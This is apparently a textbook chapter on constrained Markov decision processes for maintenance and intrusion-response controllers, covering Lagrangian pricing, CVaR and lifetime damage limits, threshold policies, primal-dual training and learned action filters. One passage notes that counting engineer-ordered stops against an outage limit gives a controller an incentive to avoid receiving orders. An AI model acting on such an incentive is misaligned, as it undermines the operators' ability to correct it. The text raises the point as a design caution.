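The policy needs only a small amount of randomness. With $|S|$ states and $K$ cost limits, the average-reward programme has $|S| + K$ independent constraints, because one flow equation follows from the others and the "sum to one" rule takes its place. If a linear programme has a solution, it has one with no more non-zero unknowns than independent constraints. Every state that the system keeps visiting needs at least one non-zero unknown for its action, which leaves at most $K$ for extra actions. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses a similar count to show that its best policy randomises in at most one state.

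*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a controller with $K$ limits on long-run average costs never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. The proof assumes a finite, *unichain* model, meaning that under each deterministic policy the system eventually settles into the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. Limits that do not bind require no extra randomisation. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows for its sensor-scheduling problem that if the binding limits span $r$ dimensions, a mixture of at most $r+1$ deterministic policies is enough, so a controller with five limits of which one binds needs at most two.

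Operators may dislike a controller that chooses at random, partly because an engineer who reads the log cannot tell whether a given decision was correct. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* proves that, with a single limit, a "round-robin" policy, which follows a fixed rotation, is also optimal. In the example, the controller would continue at every fourth warning. It would earn the same 5.5 at the same average risk, and anyone could check its decisions against the log.

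A controller could instead randomize once at the outset, continuing at every warning with probability one quarter and at none otherwise. Its expected risk at the first warning is also 0.5%, but one service in four then runs at four times the limit, while the other three leave their allowance unused.

Randomness also complicates the transformation from an SMDP to an MDP with equal steps. The transformed model lets the agent choose at random again at every artificial step, even in the middle of an action. For the machine, if half the steps are spent continuing (70 hours on average) and half stopping (5 hours), the agent continues at only one warning in 15. The designer should therefore divide the frequency of each action by its duration before calculating the probabilities.

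### The multiplier as a price

The second method puts a price on the cost. For one limit $d$ and a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the *Lagrangian* is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

Suppose an opponent picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can push $L$ down without end by raising $\lambda$. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_r(\pi)$. Maximising over policies against this opponent is therefore the original problem. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the form that most algorithms use, which reverses the order:

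$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi\, L(\pi, \lambda).$$

For a finite model in which some policy satisfies the limits, both orders give the same value because the problem can be written as a linear programme. For undiscounted totals, Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the two values are equal under suitable conditions.

The reversed order is convenient because, once $\lambda$ is fixed, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses this to work backwards from the last step again.

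In the warning example,

$$L = 10p + 4(1-p) - \lambda\,(0.02p - 0.005) = 4 + 0.005\lambda + p\,(6 - 0.02\lambda).$$

When $\lambda < 300$, the last bracket is positive, so the best response is to continue at every warning, and $L = 10 - 0.015\lambda$. When $\lambda > 300$, the best response is always to stop, and $L = 4 + 0.005\lambda$. The two lines cross at $\lambda = 300$, where $L$ reaches its minimum of 5.5.

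The multiplier is the gain per unit increase in the limit, for small increases. With a multiplier of 300, raising the limit from 0.5% to 0.6% lets the controller continue at 30% of warnings and earn 5.8, a gain of $300 \times 0.001 = 0.3$. The designer can also use the multiplier to check the limit. If customers would lose records worth 5,000 units in an accident, a multiplier of 300 means the limit is too loose, because at the margin the operator is accepting accidents for a gain of 300 each. If the multiplier is zero, the limit does not affect the policy.

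But a penalty alone does not reproduce the constrained policy, because the limit is still needed to select the right mixture of continuing and stopping. At a penalty of 299 the controller always continues, and at 301 it always stops. At exactly 300 the two actions are equally good, so it is optimal to continue at a quarter of warnings, which meets the limit, but also to continue at all of them, which carries four times the permitted risk.

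A fixed penalty is also sensitive to changes in the reward. With a penalty of 400, continuing is worth $10 - 8 = 2$ and the controller always stops. If traffic grows and continuing earns 13 instead of 10, its worth rises to 5 and the controller always continues. A controller under the 0.5% limit would still continue at one warning in four. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that an agent with a collision penalty of −100 may still choose to crash if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the designer has scaled the penalty badly, or if the agent's value estimates are wrong in unfamiliar states.

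Limits depend on accurate estimates too. If the true chance of damage is 4%, the "safe" policy runs a risk of 1% per warning, twice its limit, and nothing in the programme reveals the error. (The linear programme takes the transition probabilities as known.)

### Limits on outage

The long-run average suits outages that recur, so a limit on it is a natural start.

Simunic, Benini and De Micheli, in *Event-Driven Power Management of Portable Systems*, solved a small shutdown problem of this type. A laptop's hard disk uses 1.8 watts when idle and 0.65 watts when asleep, but needs about 40 milliseconds to wake up, during which requests wait. They modelled the disk as a constrained SMDP and used linear programming to minimise energy under a limit on performance. The policy is a probability of putting the disk to sleep when it is idle. In simulations of two hours of use, a disk with a sleep probability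 of 0.3 used about two-thirds of the energy of one that never slept. Raising that probability from 0.15 to 0.3 increased the total time requests spent waiting by 32%.

Durations mattered here as well. A simpler model that gave every transition an exponentially distributed duration underestimated energy and waiting by up to 25%. The simulations agreed with the optimisation to within a few percent, but the simulator used the same description of the disk, so the agreement supports the calculation without showing that the model describes the disk accurately.

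An average over many runs can hide a bad run. Baykal-Gürsoy and Gürsoy (2007), in *Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, study a stricter limit, on the average cost per unit of time in each run. They construct randomised policies that meet this limit and are as close to optimal as desired, provided the SMDP is *communicating*, which means that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. A service that can always restart fits that condition. In such a service, the results of flipping a coin at each warning even out over a long run, unlike the result of a single flip at the start.

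A limit on the long-run average outage may not be enough for a customer, though. Compare a controller that stops for 10 minutes of maintenance every month with one that never stops but has a 1% chance each month of a 1,000-minute breakdown. Both average 10 minutes of outage a month. A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) can rule out the second controller while allowing the first. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) defines $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ as the expected cost in the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of runs. If each month is a run, the expected outage in the worst 5% is 10 minutes for the controller that does maintenance and $0.01 \times 1{,}000 / 0.05 = 200$ minutes for the one that does not.

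*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the same idea in inventory control, where a limit on average shortages would not account for a rare surge in demand. The survey uses $\alpha$ for the fraction of worst outcomes, while other papers may write the same 5% as 95%, so anyone who copies a limit should check which convention it uses.

If a contract allows at most 40 minutes of outage each month, the limit has to hold on every run. *E²CFD* (2024) writes such a requirement as $z_t \ge 0$ at every step with probability one, where $z_t$ indicates whether the accumulated cost is still within its limit. In practice, the controller tracks the remaining allowance in its state and rules out any action that could exceed it. With 15 minutes left, it may start a restart that takes at most 10, but not one that could take 20. This method requires a known upper limit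 on how long each action can take, which doesn't exist for a restart that can hang.

*Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer version of this memory. Its controller puts a base station's radio units to sleep while keeping the average rate of dropped packets low and average throughput high. A counter with 10 or 100 levels rises when service falls short and falls when it recovers, and the reward drops as the counter rises. The counter gives the controller information that a policy based only on present traffic lacks, but because it only penalizes poor service, it doesn't guarantee adequate service in any particular month.

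Most services can sensibly use an average limit for ordinary maintenance and a CVaR limit for long breakdowns. A limit on every run makes sense where the contract requires it and the operator can bound how long each action takes.

### Limits on permanent damage

The 0.5% limit is less strict than it looked because damage, unlike an outage, is permanent. If the controller faces 200 warnings over its life, the chance of damage is $1 - 0.995^{200}$, about 63%.

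If the limit applied to a literal long-run average, it would not exclude any policy, because one-off damage does not affect such an average. The example avoided this only by treating each warning as a fresh start, as though somebody had repaired the damage since the last one. The theory also becomes harder when damage is avoidable, because the model is then no longer unichain. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* finds that in the general case the optimal policy for average rewards is randomised and changes over time.

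A discounted limit can also allow a controller that is certain to cause damage eventually. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 0.1% chance of damage at every step, the discounted chance of damage is $0.001/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.999)$, or about 0.99%, which meets a limit of 1%.

The designer usually wants to limit the probability of *ever* causing damage, and a standard CMDP can express this limit. If entering the damaged state has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and costs are undiscounted, then the expected total cost equals the probability of ever entering that state. Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Constrained total undiscounted continuous-time Markov decision processes*, prove under standard conditions that such problems have an optimal policy that depends only on the present state. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* reaches a similar result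 for randomised policies in discrete time.

For a lifetime limit of 1% over 200 warnings, the controller may continue at only about 0.25% of them, an average of 0.5 continuations per lifetime, because $1 - (1 - 0.02 \times 0.0025)^{200} \approx 0.01$.

| Fraction of warnings at which the controller continues | Reward per warning while undamaged | Chance of damage over 200 warnings | Expected total reward |
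|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0% | 800 |
| 0.25% | 4.015 | 1% | 799 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 63% | 696 |
| All | 10.0 | 98% | 491 |

The last column drops the fresh-start assumption, so damage ends the service's income. The "best" policy from the start of the section then earns less than always stopping. The 0.25% policy also earns slightly less, because it spreads its risk evenly over the service's life and an early accident loses many years of income. If the model records how many warnings remain, the best policy under the 1% limit is to stop at the first 199 warnings and continue at the last one with probability one half. This earns 803, only 3 units more than always stopping, and most operators would not think that worth a 1% chance of permanent damage.

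The limit is still necessary even though damage means losing future income. Without a limit, the best policy stops at the first 154 warnings and continues through the remaining 46, when it has less than about 300 of future income to lose. This policy earns about 919 and causes damage 61% of the time.

Some bad states are not absorbing, such as running temporarily without a disk backup. For these, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a limit on probability into a limit on total cost. Over the steps $0$ to $T$, each unsafe step costs $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe step costs $-\delta/(T+1)$. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so it is also at most $\delta$. The conversion is stricter than necessary when unsafe periods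 are long. If each lasts ten steps, the probability that any occurs is limited to $\delta/10$.

With discounting, the guarantee requires a smaller constant, which limits the discounted number of unsafe steps to $\delta\gamma^T$. For 200 steps and $\delta = 1\%$, that limit is about 0.14% at a discount factor of 0.99. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is less than one in a hundred billion, which in practice forbids all risk.

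CVaR adds little when damage is all or nothing. If the chance of damage is 1%, the CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$, so a CVaR limit of 0.2 is equivalent to a 1% limit on the chance of damage. CVaR becomes useful when the amount of damage varies, from one lost table to the entire database.

The zero-cost requirement in *E²CFD* is that damage must never happen on any run. In the example, only the policy of always stopping meets it. This rule is right for actions the controller can do without, such as deleting the only backup. But if even an orderly stop has a one in a million chance of corrupting the database, no policy satisfies the rule. For permanent damage, the designer should therefore forbid the actions that have a safe substitute and put a lifetime limit on the probability of damage from the rest.

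### Limits that no policy can meet

Suppose the sales department adds a rule that at most half of warnings may end in a stop. The controller must then continue after at least half of them, but the original 0.5% limit allows it to continue after at most a quarter, so no policy is feasible.

With two actions, it is obvious whether any policy can meet the limits, but with thousands of states it is not. The linear programme provides a test. Every policy has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow equations, so if the programme has no feasible solution, no policy meets the limits in that model. Conversely, if it has a feasible solution, some policy meets all the limits. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves this converse for a much more general class of models. A method that only adjusts penalties gives no such clear signal, because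 when no policy meets the limits its multipliers keep growing, which can look like slow progress.

Liu and colleagues define the *Slater constant* of a single limit as the gap between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. For the damage limit alone, the lowest achievable risk is zero, so the gap is 0.5 percentage points. With the sales department's rule in place, the lowest achievable risk is 1%, so the gap is −0.5 points. A negative gap means that the limits conflict. If the gap is positive but small, a slight error in the estimated risks could still make them conflict.

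With several limits, the designer can relax each limit $d_i$ to $d_i + \xi_i$, where $\xi_i \ge 0$, and minimise the sum of the $\xi_i$. This problem always has a solution, but an unweighted sum treats a minute of outage and a percentage point of damage as interchangeable. The designer can avoid this by ranking the limits and solving three programmes in order. The designer first finds the smallest possible excess over the limit on permanent damage and fixes it, then finds the smallest excess over the outage limit given that value, and finally maximises reward within both relaxed limits.

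In the example, if damage ranks first, the controller continues at 25% of warnings, stops at the other 75% and earns 5.5. This exceeds the sales department's limit on stops by 25 percentage points. If outage ranks first, the controller continues at 50% of warnings, runs twice the permitted risk and earns 7. The higher reward for the riskier policy is a reason not to let reward decide the ranking. Irreversible harm should generally rank first, because an operator who has been too cautious about it can relax the limit later.

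The controller should not settle such a conflict silently while running. It can report that its limits conflict and keep its current ranking. The people who set the limits can then decide whether to change one or pay for a better option, such as a spare server that keeps the site up during a stop.

The outage limit should also specify whose stops count. If it includes stops that the engineer orders, each order uses up part of the controller's allowance, so a policy that avoids receiving orders has more left for its own maintenance. If those stops are excluded, the limit no longer creates an incentive to avoid orders.

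## Approximating the policy when the exact one is out of reach

A linear programme has one unknown for every state-action pair, and its policy works only if the agent knows the current state. Few real services are small enough and observable enough for this method. In the radio-sleep study by Levina and colleagues, each of four radio units can stay awake or enter one of four sleep modes, which gives $5^4 = 625$ joint actions. Ten such units would have nearly ten million. The state also includes continuous traffic loads, so no finite list can cover every state.

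Hidden states are the harder problem. An agent that can't observe the true state has to act on a *belief*, the probability of each possible state given everything it has seen and done. Suppose the web controller's disk is either healthy or failing, a fault starts with probability $p$ at each step, and the latest reading is $\ell$ times as likely on a failing disk as on a healthy one. If $b$ is the old belief that the disk is failing, the new one is

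$$b' = \frac{\ell\,\hat b}{\ell\,\hat b + 1 - \hat b}, \qquad \hat b = b + (1-b)\,p.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and error bursts five times as likely on a failing disk as on a healthy one, one burst raises the belief from 0 to about 5%. Three more in a row raise it to 23%, 61% and 89%.

The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, so a partially observable problem becomes an ordinary MDP whose state is the belief. But this MDP has infinitely many states. A fine grid can cover a single probability, but if each of ten servers may or may not be compromised, the belief consists of 1,023 independent numbers, too many for any grid to cover. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that partially observable problems belong in general to a class for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

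### Threshold policies and the intrusion case

If a designer knows from theory what form the best policy takes, they can search only among policies of that form. The most useful form for shutdown is a *threshold policy*, which shuts the agent down once the estimated probability of a fault exceeds a set level.

Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, apply this idea to a network of 31 components that clients and attackers enter through one gateway. An attack starts with probability 1% in each 30-second step. At each step, the defender sees only the number of severe alerts, milder alerts and login attempts, which together can take about 18 million combinations of values.

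The defender has up to three stops, which it must use in a fixed order. The first revokes all user certificates, the second drops traffic from addresses that the alarm system has flagged, and the third blocks the gateway. Blocking the gateway ends any intrusion but also cuts off every client. In an earlier version of the model, from *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, blocking was the only defence, so every false alarm took the service down.

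Let $L$ be the number of stops needed to defeat the attacker and $l$ the number the defender has left. Continuing earns the defender 1 for keeping the service up, minus $10/L$ if an intrusion is under way. A stop earns $50/(4l)$ during an intrusion and nothing otherwise. The episode ends after the last stop, so blocking the gateway is final in the model, although a real operator could reopen it.

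These rewards already narrow down the threshold for an attacker whom one stop defeats. A defender who always knew the truth would earn 100 on average from service before the attack and 12.5 for stopping it, or 112.5 in total. Suppose the real defender has belief $b$. Continuing for one step and then stopping is better than stopping now if

$$1 - 10b + 12.5\,\big(b + 0.01(1-b)\big) > 12.5\,b,$$

which holds when $b$ is below about 11%. At the other end, even a defender who would learn the truth one step later should stop now if

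$$12.5\,b \ge (12.5 - 9)\,b + 112.5\,(1-b),$$

which holds when $b$ is above about 93%. The best threshold lies between these values, and its position depends on how well the alerts separate attacks from ordinary traffic.

The proof that a threshold policy is optimal is short when one stop remains. The best achievable value is a convex function of the belief, and the value of stopping is a straight line that never lies above it. A convex curve can touch such a line only along a single interval, and these are the beliefs at which stopping is best. The interval includes 1, because when the intrusion is certain, every further step brings a loss of 9 and provides no new information. Stopping is therefore best from some threshold up to 1.

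With several stops, Hammar and Stadler must also assume, roughly, that higher alert counts always point more strongly to an intrusion. They prove by induction that if stopping is best at a given belief with $l-1$ stops left, it is also best at that belief with $l$ left. The thresholds therefore satisfy $\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge \dots \ge \alpha_L$, where the subscript counts the stops remaining. So the defender should revoke certificates on weaker evidence than it requires to block the gateway. The extra assumption is plausible for the measured alerts, but Hammar and Stadler judge this only by inspecting the distributions.

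The search now has at most three unknowns. The algorithm, T-SPSA, repeats four steps:

1. Toss a coin for each threshold to decide whether to shift it slightly up or down.
2. Simulate one episode with the shifted thresholds.
3. Simulate another with every shift reversed.
4. Move all the thresholds towards the better result, by an amount proportional to the difference in reward.

Each round of the search needs only two episodes, regardless of the number of thresholds. The policy stops with a probability that rises steeply around the threshold instead of jumping from 0 to 1, which gives the search a gradient to follow. For a threshold of 0.5, it stops with probability 2% at a belief of 0.45 and 98% at 0.55. Under standard conditions the search converges to a local maximum, which may not be the best one, so Hammar and Stadler run it from several starting points.

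They trained a separate policy against each of three scripted attackers that took one, two and three stops to defeat. The simulator drew its alerts from measurements taken over 21,000 steps on a virtual copy of the network that runs real software. After 10,000 training episodes, the policies prevented nearly every intrusion and seldom stopped before one began. Their rewards were close to those of a defender that knows exactly when the attack starts, and clearly higher than those of a defender that stops at the first alert or of Snort, an intrusion detector, when it drops traffic according to its own rules.

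The comparison of algorithms shows that using the threshold shape helps. PPO, a general reinforcement learning method that doesn't use this shape, also reached a near-optimal policy within an hour but learned more slowly. HSVI, a leading method for computing near-exact solutions, did not converge in the time allowed. Shiryaev's algorithm, a classical method with a single threshold, set here at 0.75, did worse than using a separate threshold for each stop.

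The results on the virtual network were close to those in simulation, which is better evidence than most work of this kind offers. However, each evaluation on that network had only five episodes, and a policy that fails one time in 20 would have a 77% chance of passing all five. The two stronger attackers produced alerts that mostly overlapped with normal traffic, and against them the defender stopped too early more often. Each policy also had the advantage of training against the attacker it later faced.

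*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) replaces the scripted attacker with one that decides when to start and stop attacking and sees everything the defender sees. The best strategies still have thresholds, which both sides learn by playing against each other in simulation.

### When the search fails, and a limit on availability

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar's doctoral thesis, includes the 2022 intrusion study with a simpler reward, which splits the bonus for defeating an attack equally among the $L$ stops. It also studies a problem that can sometimes be solved exactly, so the approximation can be checked against the exact solution. Several servers run copies of the same web service, and a controller on each decides whether to wait or restart its copy from a clean state. Always restarting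 incurs a penalty of 1 per step. The best policy is again to restart once the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a threshold, but if every copy must restart by a deadline, the threshold depends on the time left.

| Restart deadline | Exact method | Cross-entropy search | SPSA search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.12 (11 min) | 0.12 (1 min) | 0.18 (11 min) |
| 15 steps | 0.17 (237 min) | 0.17 (9 min) | 0.58 (88 min) |
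| 25 steps | 0.18 (744 min) | 0.19 (14 min) | 0.77 (124 min) |
| None | No result after 10,000 min | 0.16 (12 min) | 0.20 (4 min) |

The table gives the average cost per step, with computing time in brackets. Cross-entropy search draws many sets of thresholds at random, keeps the best and draws new ones near them. It matches the exact method to within 0.01 in a small fraction of the time. SPSA, the search that worked with up to three thresholds in the intrusion case, does badly when it has to set 24. The suspected cause, according to the thesis, is poorly chosen settings. A threshold theorem guarantees only that a good policy of that shape exists, not that a search will find it. Someone who ran SPSA alone would have had no exact answer to compare with its result, and so could have missed the failure.

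The thesis sets an explicit limit on outage in the same study. A second controller can add servers, and the service counts as available while more than a fixed number are healthy. The controller adds as few servers as possible while keeping availability above a limit such as 99.9%, which allows less than nine hours of outage a year. With the attacker's strategy fixed, the best policy chooses at random between two threshold policies, each of which adds a server when the number of healthy ones falls to its threshold. A single binding limit can require such randomisation.

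The state in this problem is just the number of healthy servers, so a linear programme can solve it in a couple of minutes, even with 1,000 servers. But the controller estimates that number from the beliefs about individual servers. If those beliefs don't reflect an intrusion, the limit still appears to be met, although real availability is lower. The threshold theorem also assumes that one more healthy server now raises the number expected at the next step by exactly one, which can't be quite true if the extra server may fail.

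On a physical testbed that started with six servers and had a restart deadline of 25 steps, the resulting strategy kept the service available 99% of the time and restarted a compromised copy after 1.4 steps on average. Restarting on a fixed schedule kept the service available 95% of the time and took 8.1 steps on average. Without restarts, availability was 16%. Each run lasted two hours, so 20 runs can show a large advantage over a fixed schedule but can't verify a downtime limit of a few hours a year.

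In testbed runs that started with nine servers, a policy tuned to a fixed attacker restarted copies at a rate of 0.07 per step when it faced a different attacker, compared with 0.05 for the strategy designed for an adaptive attacker. An adversary can therefore provoke unnecessary restarts, which interrupt service just as the attack would.

### Primal-dual training

Thresholds suit problems with one main hidden quantity. When the state has dozens of variables, researchers usually represent the policy by a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. *Primal-dual* training alternates between improving the policy at the current price $\lambda$ on cost and correcting the price:

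$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\big[J_r(\pi_\theta) - \lambda J_c(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_\theta) - d)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The price rises while the policy's cost exceeds the limit $d$ and falls while there is slack.

Reward and cost are not concave or convex functions of a neural network's weights, so it isn't obvious that this approach should work for one. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) proves that over the set of all policies, the pricing problem has the same optimal value as the constrained problem, provided some policy stays strictly within the limits. The paper also shows that for a network that can imitate any policy to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, the gap is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound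 grows with the multipliers, so tight limits and long horizons both weaken it.

The theorem concerns optimal values, not the policies that training produces along the way. In the earlier warning example, the limit on risk is 0.5% and the right price is 300. Let $\eta$ be 1,000, and suppose the policy adapts fully to each new price. At a price of 299, the controller always continues, and its 2% risk exceeds the limit by 1.5 percentage points, so the price rises by 15 to 314. The controller then always stops, which puts its risk 0.5 percentage points below the limit, so the price falls by 5 in each of the next three rounds and returns to 299.

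The risk averages exactly 0.5% over this cycle. But no single policy in the cycle has that risk, and an engineer who ends training at a random moment has a one-in-four chance of deploying a controller with four times the permitted risk. One remedy is to save the policies from a whole cycle and draw one at random for each episode, which preserves the average. That helps after training, but it can't undo damage a risky policy caused during training on a live service.

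### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues introduced *constrained policy optimisation* in 2017 to keep every update close to the limit. Starting from the current policy $\pi_k$, each update looks for a nearby policy that improves the reward while its predicted cost stays within the limit:

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d.$$

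The *cost advantage* $A_c(s,a)$ is how much more action $a$ is expected to cost than the current policy's average in state $s$. The prediction uses the states that the old policy visits, so it is accurate only if the new policy visits similar ones. The method therefore also limits the average distance between the two policies, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, to a small number $\delta$. Under these conditions the true cost of the new policy satisfies

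$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state.

This guarantee holds for every update, which primal-dual training can't offer, but it is too loose to be useful when damage must be rare. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.01$ and an $\epsilon_c$ of 0.02, the permitted excess is about 0.25. If the cost is a probability of damage with a limit of 0.005, the bound allows more than 50 times the limit. To guarantee an excess of at most 0.001, the designer would need a $\delta$ of about 0.00000015, and training would make almost no progress. Actual violations are usually far smaller than the worst case, but practical versions replace the exact problem with a local approximation and estimate costs from samples, and the bound doesn't account for either error.

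### Learned cost estimates and action filters

Primal-dual training and constrained policy optimisation both depend on an estimate of cost, which usually comes from a *cost critic*. This is a second network that learns from experience to estimate $Q_c(s,a)$, the expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, much as Q-learning estimates future reward. For a fixed policy, estimates stored in a table converge to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state often enough, but there is no such general guarantee for a neural network.

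An error in the critic passes directly into the constraint, just as a wrong transition probability does in the linear programme. Such errors are likely when damage is rare. If each continuation carries a 2% risk of damage, there is a 36% chance that 50 continuations will produce none, and the data will then be consistent with zero risk. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.5%, the designer needs 598 trials without damage.

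An *action filter*, also called a shield, removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses among the rest. The web controller's filter might remove "continue" whenever the chance of permanent damage is above a set level. With a correct model, a filter can guarantee that damage never happens, but only if every permitted action leads to states where some permitted action remains. A rule that checks only the next step isn't enough, because it could allow a database migration whose first step is harmless but leaves only bad choices for the second.

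If a filter relies on learned risk estimates, errors do more harm than their average size suggests. Suppose each of ten actions has a true risk of 2%, the filter permits at most 1%, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each action then has a 16% chance of passing by mistake, but the chance that at least one passes is 82%. The policy then chooses among the actions whose risk the filter underestimated. A designer can counter this by requiring the upper end of a confidence interval for each action's risk to be below the limit, but this also removes some safe actions.

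Designers sometimes filter out an action the agent needs. For example, a filter that forbids the defender to block the gateway, in order to keep the service available, would leave it unable to defeat Hammar and Stadler's strongest attacker, because only the third stop, which blocks the gateway, defeats that attacker. A filter should never remove the option to "stop in an orderly way and call the engineer".

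### Reward machines and the radio-sleep case

Levina and colleagues use counters to keep track of poor service. These counters are *reward machines*, small automata that run alongside the environment, change state as events occur and set the reward according to that state. If the agent can see the machine's state, the combined problem is an MDP again.

The simulated base station serves four or five users whose packets expire after a deadline and 10 to 60 users who need a minimum throughput. Its four sleep modes last 71 microseconds, 1 millisecond, 10 milliseconds and 1 second, and waking adds about half the sleep time. A sleeping unit can't wake early, however much traffic arrives, so putting one to sleep is a long action that nobody can interrupt.

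One machine tracks dropped packets and the other tracks throughput. Each has a level $l$ between 0 and $L$. If $\rho_t$ is the amount by which service falls short of its requirement at step $t$, negative when service is better than required, then

$$l_{t+1} = \min\big(L,\; \max(0,\; l_t + \mathrm{round}(L\rho_t))\big).$$

The agent's reward is the share of energy saved, compared with keeping all units awake, minus $l/L$ for each machine.

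The study compares four agents that differ only in their reward. Two use reward machines, one deep ($L = 100$) and one shallow ($L = 10$). The third subtracts the current shortfalls from its reward, and the fourth does the same but first multiplies them by weights that it adjusts after every episode, as in primal-dual training. All four use TD3, a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions, and the controller rounds its outputs to the nearest sleep mode. Each agent trains for 5,000 episodes of 30 steps.

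The agent with the deep machine saved the most energy while operating close to the service limits. It used the longest sleep mode most of the time but switched modes more often than the others. Levina and colleagues conclude that it learned to accept temporary violations in difficult conditions and compensate later. The agent with the shallow machine was more cautious and saved less energy than the one with adjustable penalties. The agent without memory or adjustable penalties mostly alternated between being fully awake and the longest sleep mode.

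Rounding may explain part of the difference between the two machines. With $L = 10$, any shortfall below 5 percentage points rounds to zero, so the machine never registers a steady excess of 4 points. With $L = 100$, only shortfalls below half a point round to zero.

The formula also implies that if the counter starts at 0 and stays below its top level for $T$ steps, the average shortfall over those steps is less than $1/T + 0.5/L$. Over 30 steps, this bound is 3.8 percentage points for the deep machine and 8.3 for the shallow one. Once the counter reaches its top level, however, further violations no longer add to the penalty.

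Two settings make the comparison less decisive. The discount factor is 0.2, so a reward three steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its value. The agent can therefore react to past violations but hardly plans for future ones. The primal-dual baseline updates its Lagrange multipliers with a learning rate of 0.01 per episode. If violations are averaged over each episode, a steady violation of 2 percentage points would take all 5,000 episodes to raise a multiplier by 1. A baseline that adjusted faster might have done better.

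### Signs of a bad approximation

A critic can underestimate costs in rare but important states and still be accurate on average, so these errors are easy to miss. If disk warnings make up one state in a thousand, even a large error there barely changes the overall accuracy. The designer should compare predicted with observed costs separately for warnings, restarts and broken oversight channels. Where there are too few observations, simulations can start from those states. An estimate of exactly zero for a dangerous action usually means that no failure has been observed yet.

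If the multiplier oscillates, training is probably alternating between risky and overcautious policies. A smaller step size doesn't always help. In the warning example, reducing $\eta$ from 1,000 to 100 shrinks the multiplier's swing from 15 to 1.5, but the controller still jumps between always continuing and always stopping. Stooke and colleagues (2020) reduce such swings by making the multiplier respond to how fast the constraint cost is changing as well as to its accumulated excess over the limit. With any method, the designer should test the exact policy that will run, because the policies seen in training can meet the limit on average even if the final one breaks it.

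Some policies meet a limit on average but break it at peak load. Suppose a web service may drop 1% of requests, averaged over time. If it drops 0.2% for 22 hours a day and 9% for the two busiest hours, the daily average is 0.93%, within the limit. But if those two hours bring 30% of the requests, the service drops 2.8% of all requests. Training can lead a learned controller to such policies, because good service takes the most resources at peak hours.

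The radio-sleep agents would be hard to check for this, because traffic and channel conditions stay constant within each training episode, so no episode contains a rush hour. For a service with a daily peak, the designer can weight the limit by requests instead of hours and set a separate limit for the busiest period. The multiplier on that second limit measures how much the objective worsens for a small improvement in peak service, which the operator can compare with the cost of another server.

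## Learning the policy while the system is running

Hammar and Stadler trained their network defender in a simulator, and Levina and colleagues did the same with their base station. A bad decision in a simulator wastes only computing time. But many operators have no simulator they trust, and even a good one leaves out some conditions the controller will meet later. The controller then has to learn on the live service, where its mistakes affect real users.

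### Counting the cost of learning

Most of the theory divides the learner's life into $N$ *episodes* of $H$ steps each, after which the system returns to its starting state. The learner picks a policy $\pi_k$ for episode $k$. Its *regret* is the reward it loses, in total, compared with $\pi^*$, the best policy that respects the limit $d$:

$$\text{Regret}(N) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k)\big).$$

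Researchers count an algorithm as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes $N$, because the average loss per episode then shrinks towards zero. The usual rate is $\sqrt N$. With a regret of $10\sqrt N$, for example, the learner loses an average of 1 per episode over 100 episodes and 0.1 over 10,000, although the total rises from 100 to 1,000.

Regret alone makes rule-breaking look good. In the warning example, the best policy within the 0.5% damage limit earns 5.5 per warning. A controller that always continues earns 10, so its regret *falls* by 4.5 at every warning. Researchers therefore also report the *constraint violation*, for which there are two definitions:

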